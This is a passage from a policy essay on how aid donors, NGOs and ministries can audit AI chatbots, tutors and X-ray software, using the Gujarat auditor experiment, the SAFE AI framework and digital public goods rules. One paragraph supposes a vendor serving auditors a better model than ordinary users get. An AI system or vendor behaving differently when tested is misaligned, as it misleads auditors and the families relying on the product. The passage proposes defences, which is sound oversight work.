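The EU AI Act depends on institutions that poorer countries would have to build. The European Commission's AI Office has about 140 staff, and every member state must appoint authorities to supervise the market. Only eight of the 27 had formally designated their enforcement bodies by the August 2025 deadline, according to Chowdhury and Das, and the technical standards that companies need were also late. If Rwanda copied the Act, it would still need staff to enforce it. European authorities also have little reason to investigate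 a product sold only in Africa.

A buyer can still use some of the assurance work done for another market. The health ministry might accept a European assessment of how the maker of an X-ray product controls its software and handles faults, because those procedures are the same wherever the clinic is. It would add its own requirements for the version installed, the threshold, film X-rays and clinics that lose their internet connection. The education office could ask the tutor's vendor for the technical file it prepared for Europe, then test the tutor on exercises from its own curriculum, written the way its pupils write.

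## Donor-funded audits and the independence of the auditor

Donors pay for many of the AI projects in aid, health and education, and they could also pay outsiders to audit the products. An NGO that can't afford to have its chatbot audited would then get an audit for free. But the auditor might hesitate to report a fault that embarrasses whoever is paying. An experiment with pollution auditors in India offers unusually good evidence on this problem, because researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, then measured both how honestly the auditors reported and the pollution itself.

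### What an AI audit examines

An auditor of the NGO's chatbot might begin with documents, such as the contract, the vendor's test results and the record of complaints. These show who is responsible for what, but not whether the chatbot's advice is right, so the auditor also needs to look at the data behind the answers, the answers themselves and what happened to the people who acted on them.

| What the auditor examines | Access needed | A fault this could reveal |
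|---|---|---|
| Documents | Contract, test reports, complaints | Nobody has the job of correcting wrong answers |
| Data | Reference and training material, and its origin | The chatbot relies on last year's grant rules |
| Outputs | A user account and the logs of real conversations | It misreads a common local word for "guardian" |
| Effects on people | Families, caseworkers and case records | Families who qualified for a grant never applied |

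An auditor with an ordinary user account can test the chatbot without the vendor's help, but only on questions the auditor thinks of. The auditor can use the logs to see what families ask and where the chatbot fails to help them. The logs also contain names and identity numbers, so the NGO might remove these first and let the auditor read the logs only on the NGO's computers. To find out why an answer was wrong, the auditor needs the vendor's instructions to the model and the model version that was running at the time.

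*SAFE AI*, a framework for humanitarian organisations (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), advises buyers to secure the right to access model documentation, the origin of training data, system logs and performance records. The right should extend to a qualified third party and outlast the contract. But a vendor can grant access only to what it has, which may not include details of the training data. An honest auditor lists in the report anything they asked for and did not get.

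### How the payer can bend the result

A payer seldom needs to ask for a false report, because it can choose a lenient auditor, leave out of the test the language in which the product performs worst, allow two days for ten days' work, or withhold the report. An auditor who wants more work may also soften the findings without being asked. Suppose a vendor pays $15,000 for a yearly audit and normally keeps the same auditor for three years. An auditor who fails the product in the first year risks losing $30,000 in later fees, and perhaps other vendors' business.

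| Who pays | What the payer may hope for | Where the audit may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | A good report to show buyers | Choice of auditor, version and languages |
| Deployer | Confirmation that it chose well | Silence about its own misuse of the product |
| Donor that also funds the product | Proof that the grant succeeded | A bad result stays unpublished |
| Pooled fund | A fair view of many products | The members' favourite subjects come first |

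Vendors sometimes pay for tests of a whole class of products. According to *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis* (Vota, 2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, is offering $5 million for benchmarks of whether AI models respond safely to people in mental distress. A benchmark that outsiders can apply to every company's models is harder to skew than an audit of one product, but the company still decides which risk to fund tests for.

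A deployer's interest in an accurate audit depends on when the audit takes place. An NGO has strong reason to want accurate findings before it signs a contract for a chatbot, because it can still refuse the product, but it may prefer not to learn about the chatbot's faults after praising it in its newsletter for a year.

A donor that pays for both the product and its assessment has a similar problem. The *EthiopiAI programme* (2025), a call for proposals from the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), asked applicants to explain how they would test their AI before deployment and evaluate its impact. This is better than asking nothing, but it leaves applicants to design the tests of their own AI, and the donor will already have backed the project by the time the results come in.

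A pooled fund collects money from several organisations and chooses the assessor itself. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) does this for studies of development programmes. At the time of the Indian experiment, its money came from UK aid, the Gates Foundation, the Hewlett Foundation and 12 other members. 3ie helped pay for that experiment and published a report on it, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

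### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

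A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $850), but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. Several of the auditors with the best reputations told the researchers that they had cut back or given up auditing because they couldn't do it accurately at a profit. Good AI tutors would leave the market in much the same way if buyers couldn't recognise them.

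The main account of the experiment is the journal article by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
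2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. Auditors knew about these back-checks in general, but not which plants the colleges would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

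Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again at every plant they could reach.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. For particulates, the dust and soot from chimneys, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit when the true share was 59 per cent, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The false readings were seldom very low; a plant that looks spotless attracts more attention than one that narrowly passes. Of the auditors' particulate readings, 73 per cent fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

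The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more truthfully in the new one, where the plant no longer chose and paid them. Some misreporting seems to have continued, because 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings in the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the colleges' measurements.

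Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, fell from about 300 to 150 milligrams per litre.

The extra auditing work cost about $400 per plant per year, and the back-checks cost another $180. Duflo and colleagues tentatively valued the reduction in pollution at $7,275 per plant, but the figures were too uncertain to rule out that society gained nothing overall.

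The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the parts depend on one another. A plant could undermine a generous flat fee with a bribe if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work despite the back-checks. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for measurements. The old system also left a great deal of room for improvement, so a similar reform of a more honest market would probably achieve less.

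A second experiment, run alongside the first, raised the average number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. In the preliminary results, the regulator cited these plants for violations more than twice as often, but it did not impose significantly more of the costly penalties, and pollution did not clearly fall. More checking seems to achieve little if a bad result costs the polluter nothing.

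Audit reports can also be ignored. Manufacturers had asked Gujarat's High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator never acted on them. In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to act on the results, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator began to require random assignment of auditors in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* adds that it also adopted a predetermined fee.

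### What could carry over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, but the central pool and the flat fee would be easy to copy. If a donor funded 20 AI projects at $500,000 each and set aside 3 per cent, the $300,000 would pay for an audit of every project at $12,500, plus a full back-check of four of them. The vendors would have no say in who did the work.

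Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year, but a donor may find only two that can judge Kiswahili answers about cash grants. Choosing randomly between two firms is still useful, because neither can win the job by promising the vendor a favorable report. But the firms would soon get to know the vendors they audited repeatedly.

Back-checks work best on a product that doesn't change. A college could return to the same chimney ten days later and measure the same pollutants in the same way, but a chatbot may have a new version by then. The second auditor needs either the version that the first one tested or access on the same day. Back-checking X-ray software is straightforward, since a locked version should give the same X-ray the same score each time. A chatbot's answers vary and markers disagree, so a small gap between two audits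 doesn't prove that anyone cheated. If the first auditor saves every answer, the second can mark them again as well as ask new questions.

Paying auditors for accuracy is the riskiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy, because accuracy there meant agreement with a second measurement. If an auditor of the NGO's chatbot earned more for agreeing with a colleague, they might leave out an unusual fault that the colleague would probably miss. Such a bonus makes sense when auditors count missed tuberculosis cases against laboratory results, but not when they judge whether an AI tutor treats pupils with respect.

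Gujarat's plants also knew their audit dates in advance, so they could switch on their pollution controls for the day. A vendor that recognises the auditor's account could likewise give it a better model than families use. Auditors should therefore use ordinary accounts and the cheap phones that families own, and compare the answers they get with those in the logs.

The regulator is the hardest part to reproduce, because it had numerical limits for each pollutant and could close a plant or cut off its electricity. For most AI products, nobody has set comparable limits or has such powers. A donor can set limits in the grant agreement and withhold the next payment if the product fails, which may be enough to worry a small vendor. The donor has much less influence over a large company that gives schools its AI tutor for free.

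### SAFE AI for humanitarian organisations

The UK has paid for much of the groundwork for AI audits in humanitarian aid. CDAC Network, an alliance concerned with communication in crises, developed SAFE AI with the Alan Turing Institute and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* page gives August 2026 as the date of the current version, 1.2. The framework is free and sorts uses of AI into three risk tiers:

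- **Tier 1** covers internal uses with advisory, easily reversible results, such as translating a report for staff. The basic assessment should take one or two days.
- **Tier 2** covers AI that influences which people or places get priority, while staff still decide. It needs a full impact assessment and technical checks, which typically take one to two weeks.
- **Tier 3** covers AI that directly affects people's access to aid, protection or information. Affected people must help to design it, and monitoring continues for as long as it is in use.

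The NGO's chatbot belongs in tier 3 because it tells families how to get papers and grants. A tool that ranks households for cash aid would be in tier 2 if caseworkers really made the decisions, and in tier 3 if the tool made them automatically. Organisations that are unsure should choose the higher tier.

Each project passes through four stages: defining the problem, design, development, and deployment with monitoring. Each stage has a decision gate, where the organisation examines the evidence and decides whether to go on. At the first gate, for example, the NGO might learn that families would rather speak to a caseworker, and drop the chatbot before paying for it. At the last gate, the organisation keeps reviewing the product after launch. Depending on what monitoring finds, it can continue, change how staff use the product, demand that the vendor fix it, pause it or withdraw it.

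The organisation records the product's purpose, suppliers, model version, test results, risks and incidents in a Transparency Card, which also names the people responsible. It should publish the card before deployment and keep it up to date, so that an auditor has specific statements to check. Publishing the card does not count as an audit, because the organisation deploying the product writes it.

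Under SAFE AI, buyers should also put a right to audit in the contract, with more detail for higher tiers, and reject vendors that refuse. McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues explain in *SAFE AI Framework* that buyers must secure these rights before deployment, because they have little bargaining power afterwards. A small NGO may have little even before deployment if only one vendor offers a chatbot in the families' language. The framework suggests that organisations work together to put pressure on dominant suppliers.

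Under the current framework, organisations sign off and monitor their own deployments, so McElhinney and colleagues call this first phase "the foundation for that assurance, not assurance itself". In a second phase, a separate body would audit deployed systems, at no cost to organisations in the Global South. *The governance gap in humanitarian AI*, by McElhinney, Mazumder and Tjalve, argues that this body is needed because even the most capable agency can't independently verify its own claims, and small organisations can't build such a system alone.

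The second phase had no announced funding in early December 2026. In May the framework described it as "planned for investment", and the August page calls independent assurance the next step but mentions no funding. The UK may soon provide some. *Apply Now* (Vota, 2026) describes an FCDO call worth up to £11.9 million that includes independent standards and assurance for ethical AI. Bids close on 11 December 2026, and work should run from March 2027 to March 2029. Vota doesn't mention SAFE AI. The money will go to a single partnership, which must also use it for humanitarian diplomacy and rapid deployment of specialists, so auditing could end up with a small share.

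Frameworks cost much less than audits. According to ICTworks, an earlier UK competition offered up to £100,000 for a responsible AI guide for humanitarian organisations. SAFE AI fits that description.

If the FCDO funds the auditors, it will have the same conflict of interest as other donors, because it also pays for aid programmes that use AI. One of SAFE AI's five authors now works at the FCDO. The new body could protect its independence by taking money from several governments and choosing which systems to audit without consulting them.

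### What other donors pay for

Canada and the UK jointly fund AI4D, a programme for AI research in developing countries. It has a budget of more than 100 million Canadian dollars and has offered grants of up to 1 million for three-year projects, according to Granted AI's *AI Grants for the Global South*. Its research covers responsible AI governance and AI's social and economic effects. The UK has also launched the AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, the first phase of a wider collaboration among funders on evaluating AI in LMICs, according to IDRC, the Canadian agency that co-funds AI4D.

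Such research on effects can help the education office decide whether AI tutors are worth considering at all, but it is less useful for finding faults in the tutor a vendor is offering. Audits of particular products serve a different purpose, as the separate trial and safety review of the Kenyan clinical assistant showed.

Some donors pay for audit methods that others could reuse. The European AI & Society Fund has awarded €179,400 to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation, to develop and test a way of evaluating government chatbots that answer citizens' questions (*€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*). An independent commission will consider the questions of values raised by using chatbots to inform the public. A ministry in an LMIC could adapt the method but would still have to pay someone to apply it in its own languages.

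Some assessments of deployed products in LMICs are public, including the Kenyan safety review. Nobody outside the funders and vendors can tell how many others exist, so the published ones may be misleadingly favourable. Suppose donors commission audits of ten products, six pass and four fail, and the donors publish all the passes but only one of the failures. A ministry that reads all seven published audits will see a pass rate of 86 per cent, when the true rate is 60 per cent.

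### Updates, silence and shrinking budgets

An audit can become outdated the next time the model changes. If the NGO's vendor updates the model every three months during a two-year project, an audit at launch covers only the first of eight versions. Full audits of the other seven, at $12,500 each, would cost $87,500. If the first auditor leaves a test that someone can repeat for $1,000, seven repeats would cost $7,000. A repeated test can miss new kinds of fault, so the fund should keep some money for another full audit after a major change.

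Donors may also prefer not to publish embarrassing results. A donor can make results harder to withhold by committing in the grant agreement, before the audit starts, to publish them on a fixed date. That date should leave the vendor time to repair dangerous faults and reply to the findings, and the auditor may need to withhold details that would help an attacker or identify a family. The donor should also publish the audit's scope, because it could otherwise keep its promise while commissioning audits that exclude questions likely to produce embarrassing results.

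Deployers also have reasons not to disclose problems with their AI systems. At a UK government meeting in March 2025, participants said that competition for shrinking funds was discouraging humanitarian organisations from sharing what they had learned about AI, according to ReliefWeb's *FCDO SAFE AI Roundtable*. An NGO that expects to lose its grant over the first bad audit will try to avoid one. Donors would hear about more faults if they paid to correct them and ended funding only when the faults continued to cause harm.

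Funders' priorities also determine which products get examined. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* offers $10 million from ten American philanthropies for community-led work on AI, but only for work based in the United States. That is their right, but the money does nothing for an education office in Malawi. A pooled fund could reserve part of its budget for audits that deployers request and spend the rest on products picked by lottery. If the lottery picked ten of 40 high-risk products, each product would have a one-in-four chance of being audited, whether or not it interested a donor.

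Aid cuts are a more immediate threat, because it is hard to argue for an auditor's fee when the money could buy food. McElhinney and colleagues describe the period from 2024 to 2026 as the most severe contraction in humanitarian funding in a generation. Over the same period, agencies adopted AI faster, partly to save money. At the March 2025 meeting, an FCDO director said that 300 million people needed lifesaving support and the system would reach only 100 million of them.

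An audit is easier to justify when the AI decides who receives aid. If a targeting tool directs $5 million in cash grants, a $50,000 audit costs 1 per cent of the money distributed. The audit is worth paying for if it keeps more than 1 per cent of the grant money from going to the wrong households. It would not be worth spending $50,000 to audit a tool that summarises staff meetings. SAFE AI therefore tells donors to base their demands on the risk of the AI use, not the size of the grant.

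A fund with several donors is less likely to collapse when one of them leaves. If five donors each contributed $60,000 to the $300,000 pool described earlier and one withdrew, the pool could still pay for 16 of its 20 audits and back-checks of about three of them. This protection is weaker when many governments cut aid at once. Money from vendors would be steadier than money from donors. Duflo and colleagues proposed that Gujarat's regulator charge the plants and pay the auditors itself, and a fund could similarly charge AI vendors a fee. Vendors would pass some of the fee on to buyers, but they still wouldn't choose their auditors.

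Local auditors can also keep the work going after a donor leaves. The colleges that did Gujarat's back-checks already existed and had experienced staff. AI4D supports 12 AI labs in sub-Saharan Africa, and university departments elsewhere could take on similar work. Local auditors know the language and cost less to send to a camp or clinic than foreign consultants. In a small country, however, the auditor may have taught the vendor's founder or may depend on the same donor for research money. A back-check by a university in a neighbouring country that shares the language would reduce this risk. The auditor should leave the NGO the test questions, marked answers and instructions for repeating the test, so caseworkers can run it themselves when the money ends.

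## Digital public goods: what openness does for checking

A test that caseworkers can repeat is most useful when the product stays the same between tests. An NGO that runs its own copy of an open chatbot can keep one version for as long as it likes and let anyone examine it without asking a vendor. A digital public good is an open product (software, data, content or an AI system) that the Digital Public Goods Alliance has reviewed and added to its public registry. Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT started the Alliance in 2019, and Kenya joined in November 2026. The Alliance's *About Digital Public Goods* presents a listing as a sign that a product meets "a clear, globally trusted standard". An education office that finds an AI tutor on the registry might therefore assume that someone has tested it.

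### Nine indicators and a review on paper

To qualify as a digital public good, a product must satisfy all nine indicators of the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard*. The table shows the evidence requested in the Alliance's *Submission Guide* and how a buyer could use it.

| Indicator | Evidence the applicant sends | Use to a buyer checking quality or safety |
|---|---|---|
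| 1. Relevance to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals | A description linking the product to particular targets | None |
| 2. Open licence | A link to an approved licence | Anyone may examine and copy the product |
| 3. Clear ownership | A copyright notice or terms of service | Shows whom to ask about a fault |
| 4. Platform independence | Open replacements for any closed parts | Shows which parts outsiders can't inspect |
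| 5. Documentation | Instructions for installing, using and changing the product | A tester can set it up |
| 6. Data extraction | How to export data that don't identify people | The buyer can analyse the data elsewhere |
| 7. Privacy and other laws | A privacy policy and, ideally, a list of laws | Safety of personal data |
| 8. Standards and best practices | A list of those the product follows | Some evidence of technical quality |
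| 9. No harm by design | Steps to protect personal data, remove harmful content and prevent harassment | Safety, as the developer describes it |

Only the last three indicators directly concern quality or safety, and none of the nine sets a minimum score. An AI tutor that got a third of sums wrong could in principle meet them all if its developer documented it honestly.

Two members of the Alliance's team review each application, and they can ask an expert about a particular indicator. The application passes or fails, normally within four to eight weeks, according to the Alliance's *DPG Review Policy*. The procedure does not include installing and testing the product. The Alliance tells applicants in its *DPG Application FAQs* that "we depend on self-reporting". Reviewers consider only the design of the core product, not how a particular ministry has set it up.

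The review is still more useful than a brochure, because the reviewers can reject a product and the applicant's answers are public. An education office could read how the tutor's developer says it blocks harmful content, then test this with a few harmful requests. Anyone who finds that an applicant's answer is false can report it to the review team. But some grants and awards require a listing, so developers have a reason to describe their products favourably.

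A listing lasts one year. Sixty days before it ends, the Alliance's system creates a renewal application, and if the developer does nothing, the system submits last year's answers. Reviewers check the answers against the latest Standard and remove a product if it fails or its developer doesn't reply to their questions. A renewed listing may therefore rest on old answers, and it doesn't show that anyone has examined the product's current version. The yearly review is better at bringing older products under new rules. In September 2025, for example, the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) added six privacy and security requirements, which existing goods must meet when they come up for renewal.

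### What an AI system must publish

The Alliance announced in May 2025 that it was accepting AI systems under new requirements, which its chief technology officer describes in *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025). A developer must publish the following under open licences: all the data used to train, validate and test the system; the code for preparing the data, training the model and running it; and the model, including its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. A chatbot that depends on GPT, Claude or Gemini can't qualify as an open AI system, and neither can a model whose owner releases the weights but keeps the training data private.

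The developer must also document where the data came from, what the system is for, how well it performed and where it fails. A risk assessment must cover bias, possible misuse and the effects on vulnerable people. The Alliance's guide *5. Documentation* makes results for separate groups and confidence intervals optional. A developer of X-ray software could therefore meet the requirement with one accuracy figure for all patients, although a ministry in southern Africa would most want to know how the software performs on people with HIV.

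Sources disagree about whether any AI system had met the Digital Public Goods Standard by mid-2026. The main study is *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which the United Nations University produced for the Asian Development Bank. In a foreword, the university's rector writes that "not a single AI system" has been recognised. The study's summary says that "very few" meet the Standard, and its main text says that none did as of 2025. The UN's digital technologies office (UN ODET) wrote "few" in its 25 June announcement of the study, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026).

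The best evidence is the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry*, which showed three AI systems among 243 listed goods in July 2026, so the foreword was probably repeating a statement that had been true the year before. The three listings mean that reviewers accepted the developers' data, code, models and documents, not that the Alliance measured how accurate the systems are.

In October 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance and three partners launched the *DPGs for AI Collection*, a separate selection of digital public goods for people who build AI. Its first items included language datasets, safety tools and a platform for comparing models. None of these is a ready-made tutor for an education office, but an NGO could use a dataset in the families' language to help write test questions.

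### The dispute over training data

The rule that all training data must be open is stricter than the Alliance's own expert group advised. More than 50 people took part in the group, which sent its recommendations to the Alliance's standards council in August 2024. As Gimpel reports in *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, the group wanted developers to publish as much data as possible. If they couldn't publish everything, they could offer a sample, artificial data modelled on the original, or instructions for applying for access. This followed the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which lets developers withhold some training data if they describe the data in detail and publish the code.

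The council chose the stricter rule anyway. Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026), in *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, defend it by arguing that a looser rule would gradually weaken the other requirements, such as doing no harm. They accept that the stricter rule excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, but they would rather develop safe ways of sharing such data first than loosen the rule now. In June 2026 the Alliance was reviewing the rule.

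Stinckwich and colleagues argue that openness is a matter of degree. They recommend describing each system with the Model Openness Framework, which lists 16 components of a model and sorts releases into three classes. They also recommend allowing controlled access to sensitive data. The Alliance uses the same framework but accepts only the most open class, so the two disagree about whether a less open system should count as a public good.

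The strict rule can exclude X-ray software that works well, because a developer that trained it on hospital patients' X-rays may have no right to publish them. The rule also requires developers to publish their test data, so a testing body such as FIND would still need its own sealed test set.

Open training data let a tester check whether a system has already seen the test cases. Suppose a tester tries an open X-ray reader on 200 cases and it gets 174 right, or 87 per cent. The tester then searches the training data and finds 80 of the 200 cases there. The software got 78 of those right, but only 96 of the 120 it had never seen, so the better estimate of its accuracy is 80 per cent. An NGO could also use open training data to find out how much text in the families' language a chatbot's model had learned from.

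A trusted tester could do both checks under a confidentiality agreement, much as medicine regulators read WHO's full assessment reports. For checking alone, controlled access would be nearly as good as publication, as long as the developer couldn't choose who got access. Publication matters more to people who want to retrain a system for their own language or clinics, which is a large part of what the Alliance is trying to encourage.

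### Are open products easier to trust?

The history of ordinary software only partly supports the argument, often made for open software, that faults can't stay hidden for long if anyone can read the code. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL, the open software that protected a large share of the world's secure websites. The faulty code had been public for two years, but very few people were paid to maintain it. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logins had become about half a second slower and traced the delay to a back door hidden in xz, an open compression tool. The engineer could find the cause because the code was public, but looked only after noticing the delay by chance.

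A checker can learn little about how an AI system will answer by reading its code. The code may show where an NGO's chatbot sends families' messages, but the checker has to question the chatbot to find out whether it gives the right fee for a birth certificate.

Published weights make such tests much easier to run. The NGO can download one version, test it and keep using it, even if the developer later releases another. A university can repeat the NGO's test on an identical copy and investigate any difference in the results. The tester can keep its questions secret by running the model on its own computer. The developer also cannot refuse to take part, as three companies did when researchers compared X-ray software in South Africa.

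The NGO gets these benefits only if it controls the copy. If a vendor runs an open model on its own servers, it can change the version as easily as the owner of a closed model can. Freezing a version also means the NGO won't receive later corrections, so it should keep facts that change, such as grant rules, in a separate document that the chatbot consults. It should also install security fixes for the software around the model.

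An open licence doesn't oblige anybody to inspect or maintain the product. Most also say that the product comes without a warranty, so a family that loses a grant because of a wrong answer will usually have no claim against the developer. The Alliance's expert group rejected "responsible AI" licences, which forbid harmful uses. Its members thought these licences were hard to enforce and might give developers a false sense of security.

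A buyer can pay separately for what the licence doesn't cover. The NGO could hire a local firm to install the chatbot, fix faults and answer for its own work, even though the firm didn't build the model. Suppose computing costs $6,000 a year and a part-time technician costs $12,000. An NGO on its own would pay $18,000 a year for a chatbot that is nominally free. If three NGOs split the technician's pay, each would pay $10,000.

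### Lessons from DHIS2 and OpenMRS

Health ministries have relied on open software for much longer than they have used AI. Many collect and analyse their clinics' reports with DHIS2, which a team at the University of Oslo coordinates. OpenMRS is an open medical-records system whose early users included HIV clinics in Kenya. Both have public forums where users report faults, and local groups that install the software and train staff. When one country reports a fault and the central team corrects it, every other country can install the correction.

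Programmers on such projects also write permanent tests for known faults. For example, if three clinics report four, six and five malaria cases, the district total must be 15. Once someone finds a version of the software that gets this wrong, an automated test can check the sum before every later release. WHO has produced a tool that searches a country's DHIS2 records for missing reports and implausible figures, so ministries don't each have to write their own.

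NGOs that use the same open chatbot could copy this routine. Each time a caseworker found a dangerous answer, the NGO would remove any personal details from the question and add it to a shared list. Every NGO would then try the list on a new version before switching to it. Unlike with the malaria total, somebody would still have to read the replies.

The shared work costs money even when the software is free. Norway's aid agency has long helped fund the DHIS2 team in Oslo, and countries also need their own servers and trained staff. Kenya set up a national office for open-source software in 2025 with European Commission funding. It plans to expand its training in development, security and governance from 70 civil servants to more than 200. A district education office has no comparable staff, so it would depend on a ministry or local firm to run an open tutor.

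Maintainers also often don't know who uses their software. In 2026 researchers at the Digital Public Goods Alliance looked for deployments of 18 open software products and found 244 in 103 countries, about three-quarters of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The products' owners had often not heard of these deployments, because governments can install open software without telling anyone. A developer that found a dangerous fault in an open X-ray reader might have no list of clinics to warn. Clinics can reduce this risk by registering with the developer when they install the software.

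The count shows that governments want open software, but it doesn't measure how well the software works for them. Nearly 40 per cent of the deployments were still pilots or under construction. Excluding DHIS2, ten countries had several products meant for basic public systems such as identity and payments, but the researchers could verify working connections between them in only three: Ethiopia, Tonga and the Philippines. Connecting products is part of local implementation, which the Standard does not cover.

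A large community may also neglect the needs of its smaller members. Stinckwich and colleagues cite research on DHIS2 by Nicholson, Nielsen, Sahay and others, who found that designing a platform for worldwide use can work against users in particular places. Donors' priorities can also take precedence over those of remote communities. A fault that distorts a figure donors use in many countries will probably get attention sooner than one that affects only one district. Because the code is open, the district could correct the fault itself if it can find a programmer.

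### Building the capacity to check

One of the ten recommendations from Stinckwich and colleagues is to invest in local evaluation and audit capacity as a prerequisite for adopting AI systems that are digital public goods. Gimpel and Mirón Torres say the steps under discussion include regional AI evaluation centres and university courses. They see this work as a responsibility of governments, donors and development banks as well as the Alliance, whose Standard doesn't require developers to adapt a product to local conditions.

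The recommendation is sensible, but it rests mainly on expert opinion. The study combined a review of existing work with interviews and a survey. Thirty-seven people, many from UN bodies, answered the survey. Twenty interviewees answered a question about whether open AI needs its own definition. Nine said yes, four said no and seven wanted to extend the existing definition. The study didn't compare countries that had built evaluation capacity with countries that hadn't, so it can't show how much difference such capacity makes.

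The survey gives some support for treating openness and public benefit as separate. Respondents who attached more importance to a system being strictly open-source tended to attach less to its being good for the public. With only 37 answers, though, a correlation weaker than about 0.3 could plausibly be due to chance. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI also cared more about a system being free of charge. They may have the most to gain from open products and the least money to check them.

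A strict rule that offices must have trained evaluators before adopting an open tool could backfire. An education office without evaluators would have to turn down an open AI tutor but could still accept a closed one, which outsiders would find harder to examine. If the rule applies at all, it should apply to both open and closed tools, and only for high-risk uses.

The office also doesn't have to employ all the evaluators. A regional centre could download an open tutor, test its mathematics and publish every question, answer and setting. A teacher-training college in each country could then repeat part of the test on the same version, using exercises from its own curriculum. With a closed tutor, the college would need the vendor's cooperation to be sure it was testing the same version.

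## What the deployer must still do: acceptance tests, contracts and monitoring

Even if a regional centre and a teacher-training college have both tested the AI tutor, the district education office still has to decide what the tutor is for, which mistakes it won't accept, whether the tutor suits the district's pupils and when to switch it off. The office can pay others to do much of the supporting work, such as marking answers, but it must make these decisions itself.

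### Four decisions that stay with the office

Nobody can test the tutor without knowing its intended use, and the vendor's description will probably be too broad. "Supports secondary learners" could cover homework at home or lessons in a crowded classroom with one tablet for every two pupils. The office could write instead that first- and second-year pupils will use the tutor in two mathematics lessons a week, in pairs, with a teacher in the room. It should also list what the tutor is not for, such as marking examinations or advising pupils on personal problems. The Brazilian government's *Modelo de Ficha de Sistema de IA (AI System Card)*, a template for describing AI systems in public services, requires both intended and excluded uses, even for low-risk systems. An agency can also declare that any use it hasn't listed as intended is out of bounds.

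Which errors are intolerable depends on what matters to the district. A laboratory can measure how often the tutor gives away a solution, but it can't decide whether one time in 20 is too often. In *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that build and use AI in health, justice and other public services. They found that experts such as doctors and lawyers play a central part in defining a good answer and an unacceptable failure. For a mathematics tutor, the experts are teachers. Parents and pupils should also help decide which errors are intolerable, because they may worry about things that teachers overlook, such as a tutor that asks children about their families.

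Evidence that the system fits local conditions has to come from the district's own schools, even if a university collects it for the district office. It includes the order in which schools teach topics, how pupils mix languages when they type, and whether the internet connection keeps working when it rains.

The office also has to be able to stop using the AI tutor. A testing body can withdraw its approval, but it can't tell teachers what to do with their classes instead. Someone at the office needs the authority to suspend the tutor, and teachers need an ordinary lesson to fall back on. If the district has cut its mathematics teachers because it has the tutor, it will no longer have enough staff to teach without it.

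A district office may have only a few staff, and advice that gives them more to do can easily turn into paperwork. ICTworks reports the view that AI products change faster than an under-resourced non-profit can vet them, and that extra assessment forms would be ineffective. That is a good argument against long questionnaires, but the four decisions fit on one page and determine which of the remaining checks are worth doing.

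### Writing the acceptance test

An acceptance test is the buyer's own trial of a product before agreeing to use or pay for it. The Center for Global Development's playbook has four levels of evidence. To meet its minimum for the first level, a team chooses two or three qualities to score, including at least one measure of safety, sets the score the product must reach before deployment, collects at least 30 to 50 test items and has experts review the answers.

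The education office could start by drawing 12 schools by lot, then 25 pupils' exercise books from each, and copying out one mistake from every book. This gives 300 real errors in the pupils' own words and spelling. Teachers type these into the tutor from an ordinary pupil account, in whichever language the pupil would have used. Using real errors is better than asking teachers to invent them, because teachers tend to remember the interesting ones.

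Teachers then score each reply with four yes-or-no questions:

- Is the mathematics correct?
- Does the reply address the mistake this pupil made?
- Does it leave the pupil something to work out?
- Could a pupil of this age understand the language?

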